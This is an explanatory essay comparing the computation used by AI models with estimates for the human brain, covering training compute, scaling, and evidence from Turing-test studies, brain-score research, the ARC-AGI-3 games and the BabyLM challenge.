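The calculation counts only the model's operations, so it doesn't show that Mistral Large 4 does a brain's work with a two-hundredth of the computation. A program can need few operations because it is efficient or because it does less. A chess program, for example, does less than a honeybee because it can't fly or find flowers. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes Christiano as saying that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess much better than a person. Byrnes estimates that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

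Carlsmith's figure covers everything the brain does to perform cognitive tasks, including seeing, controlling movement and learning, while Mistral Large 4 handles text and images. Lautier reports that the model ranks only fifth among models with published weights on a general intelligence index.

Byrnes made a narrower comparison between GPT-3 and the parts of the cortex that handle language and concepts. He assumed that these parts do 10% of the brain's computation, at 10^13 FLOP/s, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that running GPT-3 on one token and calculating how to adjust its parameters takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which made GPT-3 ten times more efficient per thought. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the usual estimate for both steps is 6 FLOP per parameter, or about 10^12 FLOP in total. This reduces the advantage to about threefold, and even that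 assumes one token is equivalent to one thought.

If a model using less than exascale computing performs a particular task as well as a person, then that task doesn't require exascale computing, however much computation the brain uses for it. If the model fails, the reason may be unrelated to its FLOP/s.

### Training a model

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Running the model takes 2, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4, which is more than the rough doubling Carlsmith allowed for. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. If Mistral Large 4 learned from 20 trillion, its training took:

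52 × 10^9 active parameters × 6 FLOP × 20 × 10^12 tokens = 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A single stream of the finished model would take 38,000 years to use that much computation. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Even if each chip was only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, together they would have sustained 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s and could have finished training in 24 days. So training the model within weeks probably took more than exascale speed, at low precision, even though running it takes a tiny fraction of exascale.

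The largest models take far more. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On a machine that sustained exascale speed, this would take:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^18 FLOP/s = 5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 16 years

Such a machine is small by AI companies' standards. About 1,250 H100s running at 40% of their peak could sustain 10^18 low-precision FLOP/s. A company would have to sustain about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s to finish Grok 4's training in three months.

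Outside estimates of training compute vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* marks its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. An unofficial estimate in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* puts a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, at about 10^27 FLOP. That estimate is based on an assumption about what a company of Anthropic's size could use (about 200,000 H100s or equivalent chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed), not on evidence of what Anthropic did use. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, its training would still take more than a year and a half on an exascale machine.

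These figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that its development, including experiments, probably used more. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final runs. A company could skip most of these experiments if it already knew exactly what to do, but the first company to build a new kind of system has to run them to find out.

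### Thirty years of a brain

A person's brain does its learning and its work on the same hardware. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain gets through the following in 30 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 30 years × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds a year ≈ 10^24 FLOP

This is about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training, and an exascale computer could do it in 11 days. The result depends on the brain's rate:

| Brain's rate, FLOP/s | Total in 30 years, FLOP | Time on an exascale computer | Compared with Grok 4's training |
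|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | under 3 hours | one fifty-thousandth |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 11 days | one five-hundredth |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 3 years | one fifth |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 30 years | twice as much |

At any speed in Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, 30 years of brain activity takes less computation than training Grok 4 did. These totals include everything the brain does, asleep and awake, so they overstate the computation it uses for learning.

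They also count against a simple version of the hardware-first view. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If we work back from Grok 4 at that rate, the largest runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2021. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed that many 8-bit operations in about five minutes at peak speed. If 10^15 FLOP/s is roughly right for the brain, AI companies have had a lifetime's worth of computing for years but lack a way to learn as much from it as a person does.

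### The gap Byrnes describes

Byrnes compares the computation needed to produce a capable system with the computation needed to use it. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as having that engineer work for a year. For AI, he cites the writer Holden Karnofsky, who put the same ratio at "several hundred million". Byrnes says he has no great explanation for this gap of about seven orders of magnitude, except that different algorithms are different.

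The gap is smaller for some current models. If Mistral Large 4 trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took as much computation as running one stream for about 38,000 years. That ratio is still nearly 2,000 times the human one, but far less than Karnofsky's figure, which Byrnes thinks came from extrapolating to much more capable systems. The ratio would be ten times higher if the model ran at a tenth of the speed, because each year of use would take a tenth of the computation.

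One possible explanation is that people die too soon to finish their training. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, has argued that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, if the rules relating a language model's best size to its amount of training data also apply to brains. Our ancestors would have died of other causes long before then, so evolution did not select for such long learning. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. People's skills often level off within a lifetime, which we would not expect if they were millions of years short of training.

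In 2024, Byrnes added an idea that helps explain why a system may need more capacity during training than afterward. A learner has to track a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. Most of them can be discarded after training. Developers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If Byrnes is right, a finished system can run on much smaller hardware than was needed to train it.

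If machines could learn with the human ratio of 20, hardware fast enough to run a brain-like system would be nearly enough to train it. By Byrnes's figures, one gaming computer would need about 20 years to train the system, and 240 could in principle do it in a month. The one-month figure assumes that many copies could share the learning. A child has to learn some things in order, and adding chips would not let a machine gain experience of the physical world any faster, although 240 robots could collect it at once.

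### Whether evolution counts as training

Some people think that the 30-year total leaves out most of the brain's training, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. In one version of this view, which Byrnes describes and rejects, the brain resembles a learning algorithm that trained on millions of lifetimes. One million lifetimes, at 10^24 FLOP each, would take 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's total and would take an exascale computer more than 30,000 years.

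But evolution can pass on only genes, not what an animal's synapses have learned. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information, which is far too little to set 10^14 synapses individually. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, its rules for learning, and some instincts. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could find the equivalent settings by trial and error.

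The small size of the genome doesn't prove him right, because a short set of instructions can take a very long search to find. A ten-letter password, for example, is short but hard to guess. But engineers, unlike evolution, can test one change at a time, study the brain for clues, and drop a bad design without waiting for an animal to grow up.

It is also inconsistent to add evolution to the brain's total without adding some of the history behind a model to the model's total. Grok 4's developers started from decades of other people's research, and language models learn from text that contains what a great many people found out over their lives.

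Whether to include evolution depends on the estimate's purpose. Someone who already has a learning method as good as the brain's needs only enough computing for one lifetime of learning, while discovering that method by blind search might take computing on something like the scale of evolution. AI researchers are somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows how close they are to the first. So 10^24 FLOP is a reasonable target for a very good learning method, but a poor forecast of what the first brain-like system will take.

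### The argument for more computing power

The best-known argument for putting computing power first is Sutton's "bitter lesson". He concluded from about 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. He named two such methods, search and learning. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but the program then stops improving. As computing gets cheaper, someone else overtakes them with a simpler method that can use more of it.

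His examples come from four fields. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and sounds. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors and shapes.

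Others at OpenAI had reached a similar view earlier. Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* describes an unpublished document from around 2017 by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had seen a speech-recognition system improve as he gave it more data and computation. He compared building intelligence to making snowflakes, which nobody can assemble from bits of ice but form by themselves under the right conditions. For intelligence, the conditions included the right training goal, enough experience and enough computing power.

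In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs, then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, to test their predictions. According to the formula, ten times as much training compute removes about 30% of a model's avoidable error in predicting text, if developers divide it well between a larger model and more data. Removing another 30% of the remaining avoidable error takes another tenfold increase in compute, and better prediction doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability.

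For a time, the evidence seemed to count against this approach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines from late 2024 that scaling was dead, and the widespread disappointment when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its models, measured before their final stages of training. A perplexity of 10 means that a model's uncertainty about the next token is equal to that of a choice between ten equally likely tokens.

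Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the improvement was very large. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from the way the company measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that its test set was small. If the graph is right, better prediction of text is only one source of progress, and developers can improve a model a great deal without much of it. This doesn't refute Sutton, because the later stages of training also use computation.

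Sutton's history is good evidence against building a mind by writing down everything it should know, but weaker evidence that computing power is the main thing missing. The winning methods in his examples also had to be invented, and data sets grew at the same time as computers. More computing is also of limited use where there is little data to learn from. Construction Physics points out that language models could be trained on text from the internet, whereas there is no comparable stock of examples for robots, so people often have to produce them by operating a robot's arms.

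His argument doesn't set a threshold either. It implies that a general method will do better with 10^27 FLOP than with 10^26, but not that anything special happens at 10^18 FLOP/s or at the brain's own rate. It is mostly about learning and search. A company can accept it, use 10^27 FLOP for training, and still produce a model that runs at 10^13 FLOP/s.

### How fast the requirements fall

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. An OpenAI analysis mentioned in Byrnes's post found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

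The first number measures training computation in one field up to 2019. The second measures what customers pay, so it also reflects cheaper chips, competition between companies, and small models trained on the output of large ones. The highest rates can't be applied to training. If they could, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need only about six days on an exascale computer a year later.

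Even the lower figure, a 44-fold improvement, would cut the 16 years to about four months if it applied to language models. Reaching the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime would require a 500-fold improvement, or about 11 to 12 years of progress at 1.7-fold a year.

Developers have mostly used better methods to train more capable models rather than to spend less. They find those methods partly by running experiments on large numbers of chips, so better algorithms can't fully replace computing power. But growth in computing may also have limits. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate at which training runs have grown since 2020. If both rates continued, the largest runs would take up a growing share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

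### Which claims about exascale hold up

The claim that one brain-like system could run in real time on less than exascale computing is well supported. Current models already do a wide range of language tasks at around 10^13 FLOP/s, and they stay below Carlsmith's 10^15 even with very long inputs. People who expected much higher requirements still mostly put them below exascale. In early 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes speculated that they were assuming no important improvements in algorithms. The remaining doubt is about abilities that no program has yet, because nobody can count the operations they would require.

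The claim that exascale is unnecessary for training is much weaker. It is true only in the narrow sense that a slower machine can take longer, and few developers would wait 16 years for a model. With present methods, the largest models need dozens of times exascale speed to finish training within months. The hardware-first view is therefore right that computing power matters for training, and 10^18 FLOP/s is too low a figure.

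A third claim is that a better learning method would let a modest machine do the training. The human brain is the main reason to believe this. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right and evolution supplied only a starting design, then about 10^24 FLOP of learning is enough to produce an adult, and 1,250 H100s could perform that many operations in 11 days. Nobody has shown that a method suited to chips can learn as much with that many operations. Faster chips won't provide such a method by themselves, but they let researchers test more candidates.

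## How current AI compares with people in sensing, language and learning

Recent AI systems can pass for people in short conversations, and the best can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical player. But they learned to do this from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Models trained on only as many words as a child hears still fail at some grammar that five-year-olds have mastered. Machines are also much better at recognising objects in pictures than at handling physical objects.

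### Passing for a person in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's imitation game with four programs. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. With the same instruction, they took Meta's LLaMa-3.1 for the human 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from how often they chose the people it was competing with.

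The two baseline programs did much worse. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 21% of the time. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so their similar scores suggest that a five-minute chat mostly tests whether a program sounds like a person, rather than how much it knows or how well it reasons.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that recent passes used a very simple version of the test, in which people themselves do poorly. It reasons that a machine should never score above 50%, because a judge who can't tell it from a person has to guess, so GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that many judges had the wrong idea of how a real person chats. Turing himself predicted only that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. GPT-4.5's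 judges were right 27% of the time.

A longer game with expert judges would be harder. The survey *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes language models as good at the rules and patterns of language but uneven at using it to get things done.

### Language models and the brain's language areas

Some researchers test whether language models process language as the brain does by comparing the models' internal workings with the language network, a set of connected regions in the left frontal and temporal cortex. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) notes that these regions respond to both spoken and written language, and that all of a polyglot's languages activate the same network.

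In a typical experiment, people listen to a story in an fMRI scanner, and researchers feed the same words to a language model. At each point in the story, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Using part of the brain recording, the researchers find the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts the activity in each small block of brain tissue. They then use the same weights to predict the activity in a part they held back. The correlation between the predicted and real activity is the model's brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that 22 of 25 recent studies used this method.

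The samples are often small. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) used recordings from 3 people who each listened to stories for a long time, 49 who heard *The Little Prince* in English, and 10 who read short passages one sentence at a time.

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, language models are the best available models of the brain's language network. It describes a study in which researchers examined 18 language models using the procedure neuroscientists use to find this network in a person. The procedure identified units that respond selectively to language. Disabling those units damaged the models' language abilities far more than disabling random ones, and their activity matched the brain's more closely.

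The survey also reports a test that gives better evidence than a correlation in old recordings. Researchers used a language model to choose sentences that should make the network respond strongly or weakly, then showed them to new participants. The predictions were right, but the responses depended mainly on how surprising a sentence was and whether it was well formed. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori and Kay (2026) found that surprise alone explains the responses fairly well in the frontal part of the network. They also found that the features most useful for predicting brain responses carry the most general information in the model, which suggests that the match is more than an accident of fitting thousands of numbers.

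Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested whether coincidence could explain the models' scores for predicting brain activity. Brain activity and many features of a story change gradually, so they can rise and fall together even when they are unrelated. Jia therefore compared each model's predictions with those from controls, such as random numbers and the model's own activity shifted in time so that it no longer matched the words. The brain recordings came from electrodes in or on the brain and from magnetic sensors outside the head.

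The model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never beat both the baseline and the best control. To check that the procedure could detect a real match, Jia treated one brain recording as if it were a model and compared it with another. The procedure detected a match in one collection of recordings but not in a second, so the test may be too strict for some data. The study is a single-author preprint that reanalyses processed data, and Jia does not claim that language models can never match brains. The results are still a good reason to distrust a brain score published without such controls.

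In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly, and the models' language abilities got worse. That fits with a real connection between the models and the brain, although it could simply mean that both need the same information about language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites work in which untrained models already predicted brain activity to some extent and training improved the prediction. It also cites work in which larger models matched the brain better, but only until they reached about human-level skill with language.

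A brain score doesn't show that a model uses the brain's mechanism. Two systems can represent the same information but process it quite differently, and none of these models contains spikes. A high score doesn't help estimate computing requirements either, because it doesn't measure how many operations each system needs. The language network is also only one part of the brain.

### Recognising things and acting on them

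The 2022 study that estimated how many images a five-year-old has seen also compared children with image classifiers on distorted pictures. Children aged four to six recognised the objects better than classifiers trained on the standard collection of about a million images. Training on much larger collections has since made classifiers far more robust and narrowed the gap, but they needed many more labelled examples than any child gets.

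Recognition is no longer the main obstacle in simple artificial scenes either. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI, reached this conclusion about its puzzle games, ARC-AGI-3. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a harness, which is software that passes information between a model and a task and can also supply tools or strategies. In one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. The picture was the same both times, so the model must have seen well enough to play. In another game, it scored 0% either way, because a strategy people had designed for some games didn't carry over to others.

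These games leave out most of what makes the physical world difficult. Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, which takes at most 16,384 bits to describe, about a seventieth of the bits in a picture that AlexNet classifies. Nothing moves while the player is thinking, so a model can take a minute over each move. Some games also have an undo button. A robot clearing a table has to judge how a plate will slip in its grip, react before it falls, and deal with the pieces if the plate breaks.

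Moravec's paradox still describes this difference fairly well. When LeCun remarked in July 2026 that there were no domestic robots, language models were already writing much of the software at AI companies. Faster chips would help a robot respond in time, but they would not give it knowledge of how a wet glass behaves or the training examples that robots lack. A better way of learning from video, such as the one LeCun is working on, might make up for some of the missing examples.

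### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns something new within a single session. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game uses some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on the grid. The player has to find out what these controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that past reading should be little help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

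People can solve all of the games, but a typical person who played the whole set would probably fail some of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the test if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. For many of the games, six or more of the ten finished.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on winning. For each completed level:

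**Level score = (actions a typical successful player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²**

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the person earns a small bonus, but this can't lift the score for a whole game above 100%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A total of 63% could mean the AI finished every level but used about 26% more actions than people, or that it played efficiently but failed some of the later levels.

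When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model it tried, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different results for OpenAI's newest model on two harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

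| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol got its score on the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

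### What the two scores suggest about memory

Astra could evidently work out almost all of the games. With OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning, it scored 34 points higher than on the standard harness at maximum effort. Much of what it lacked on the standard harness was access to its own earlier work. A player who has to rely on brief notes may forget why a rule seemed right or which ideas had failed, and may waste actions finding out again.

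*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the new games would require. The results support this, but they don't show which part of OpenAI's system matters most, because the preserved reasoning and the condensed history were used together. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed with visible notes alone. But the human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, without a notepad, so preserving the model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison closer to how people played.

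Keeping the earlier work also reduced the cost. The standard runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000, and the runs with OpenAI's context management cost between $17,000 and $24,000, at least a third less at every effort setting. Price is only a rough guide to the amount of computing, but the better method raised the score and probably also reduced the number of operations.

At maximum effort with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Claims that machines are slow to learn new tasks now need to specify the kind of task.

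Astra's best run cost an average of about $340 a game across the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

The scores don't show why Astra did so much better than Sol. The improvement might have come from more training compute, better training methods or practice on similar games. Such practice is a real concern with tests of this kind. While solving an earlier ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, which it hadn't been given, so its training data probably contained a good deal of ARC material. The Foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by keeping the scored games private and making them unlike the public ones. The Foundation also does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks.

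### Keeping what was learned

A person who finishes one of these games may play the next one better, and may still remember the first a month later. Astra improves during a game through its notes and stored reasoning, while its parameters stay the same. Without them, it would start the game again as a beginner. ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so it does not test continual learning.

A long enough record could replace some of this learning. An assistant that can look up everything it has done for a company may not need to change its parameters to remember a customer's name. But skills are harder to write down than facts. Someone can read a full account of how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. A growing record also has to fit into the model's context, and the million tokens that Mistral Large 4 accepts are less than 1% of the words that a child hears by the age of 13.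 Condensing the record saves space by dropping details, some of which the system may later need.

Some systems do adjust their parameters while solving a task. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the examples in front of it before it answers. The earlier ARC tests used still puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. An entrant in the Foundation's 2024 contest used test-time training to reach 53.5% on the first ARC test, against about 20% for the winner in 2020. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, combined it with artificially generated puzzles and scored 24% on the harder second test with a model of only 4 billion parameters. This progress came from a new method rather than a larger model. But such systems usually discard the adjustment after each puzzle, so they don't build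 up knowledge from one to the next.

Training a neural network on new material can damage what it knew before, because it uses the same parameters for many different things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, if a model learns French and then trains only on Spanish, its French may keep getting worse because nothing in the Spanish training penalises changes that harm it.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, and computing power does help with that. Taken to the extreme, a developer could retrain the whole model whenever it has something to learn. By the earlier estimate, training Mistral Large 4 took 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so doing it again every day would take:

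6.2 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds = 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Retraining one model on all its old material once a day would take about 70 times exascale computing. Mixing in a small sample of old material takes far less, but the developer has to choose a sample that protects everything worth keeping. People learn all day without reviewing everything they learned before. More computing makes full retraining practical for an occasional update, but a system that learns separately from each of its users needs something closer to what the brain does.

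### Learning from a child's amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. One category allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, which is half the larger category's limit.

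Its usual test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the shed are lost" and "The keys to the shed is lost". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. For the human baseline, 20 people judged 335 pairs each. Individually they scored close to 90%, and their pooled answers scored 96%.

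The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Ten times as much text closed about half of the remaining gap between the model and an individual person. GPT-BERT trains in two ways at once, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. About a third of its text was written by a larger language model, so it had some outside help.

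Small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner who moves the first one gets "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hear few sentences that would teach them the difference. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not follow the right rule. On a test designed around such cases, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Its score on forming questions was barely better than chance, and training on more text, up to 50 million words, did not help.

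More encouragingly, *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found signs that models from the 2024 contest had learned a wide variety of grammatical constructions, including hard cases that look the same on the surface. So models can learn a lot of grammar from a child-sized amount of text, but current methods don't learn all of it.

The contest is useful for comparing data with computing power because its rules limit only the data. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may use any number of FLOP but can go through the text only ten times. Even so, a model in the larger category can read a billion words in total, 20 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

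In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found no strong relationship between the 2025 entries' scores and the computing they had used in either of the main categories. The most effective entries changed the model's design or its training task. One, for example, concentrated on the words that were hardest for the model to predict. The relationship had been much stronger in 2024, when entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. This suggests that extra computing had helped largely by letting a model train on the same text repeatedly, which is not how a child learns.

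New methods haven't produced steady progress either. In the 100-million-word category, no official entry in 2025 beat the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, at language tasks. The most popular idea has been to arrange the text from simple to complex, as a child might meet it, but this has not reliably helped. Bazin and colleagues also found that using speech to children instead of Wikipedia made little consistent difference, which they take as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

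Training on captioned images has not helped models learn language so far, although it should if seeing the world is a means of learning language. In the 2025 results, the better of the two picture-and-text baselines averaged 55.8 on language tasks, against 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 and 63.0 for the best GPT-BERT, both trained on text alone. Only one team entered the picture-and-text category, and its model scored lower than the baselines. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held the models back. Still pictures also lack what a child learns by handling objects, so these results are only weak evidence against LeCun's view.

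By 2026 some entrants were using more computation so that their models needed fewer parameters. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) does this by passing the text through the same layers repeatedly. After training on 10 million words, its 12-million-parameter model scored 71.2% on BLiMP, almost the same as a standard GPT-BERT with 31 million parameters and well above the 65.2% of a GPT-2 with 124 million. All three models had the same word limit, so the extra computation replaced parameters but not training text.

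Models lag people much further in knowledge of the world than in grammar. In EWoK, a test of basic facts about objects, people and places, a model also chooses between two options. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a new design that beat the official GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests in the 100-million-word category. Its EWoK score of 59.5% was the best on the leaderboard at the time, but only about ten points better than guessing. A five-year-old knows that a cup will fall if nobody holds it, and probably didn't learn this from sentences.

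The organisers also hoped to test the models by giving them a few examples of a task in the prompt, but found that models this small do not reliably learn from them. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, dozens of times as much language as a five-year-old has heard. Astra's quick learning within a game may therefore depend on its slow and enormous earlier training.

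### Whether scale is still closing the gaps

People who believe in scale can point to the poor record of predictions that AI's limits would last. In March 2026, every model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and the gap between models and people looked fundamental. By September it had mostly closed. If a system can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person, it may not matter that it was first trained on trillions of words, because the developer pays for that training once and every copy benefits.

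The main weakness of this argument is that the progress did not come from scale alone. The Foundation says that models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on its first test, from 2019, even though they have become far larger since. Scores rose when developers taught models to reason at length before answering, and Astra's rose again when it could keep that reasoning. Both were new methods, but they also use the abilities of a large trained model, so progress in scale and progress in method have depended on each other.

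People who think learning is now the scarce ability can point to BabyLM, where extra computing has made little difference once the amount of text is fixed, and to the fact that AI has succeeded where examples are plentiful or a program can check the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argued along these lines in April 2026 that reasoning models work in fields that their training covers and where they can get exact feedback. Astra's results weaken the claim about training, since its makers could not have trained it on the private games. The claim about feedback still applies, because players can see when they have completed a level.

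BabyLM is also limited as evidence because it tests small models that academic teams can afford, and a method that fails with 100 million parameters might work with 100 billion. The contest also trains each model from scratch, whereas evolution has already shaped the structure of a child's brain. Poor results therefore show that today's methods need a lot of text, but they don't show that a larger system would need as much to learn another skill.

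How much inefficient learning matters depends on the job. A company that wants a program to write code or answer questions has plenty of text to train it on, and can make up for inefficient learning by buying more chips. That doesn't work as well for a robot in a cluttered kitchen, or for an assistant that must learn one employer's unwritten habits in its first week, because most of the examples they need don't exist until someone experiences those situations.
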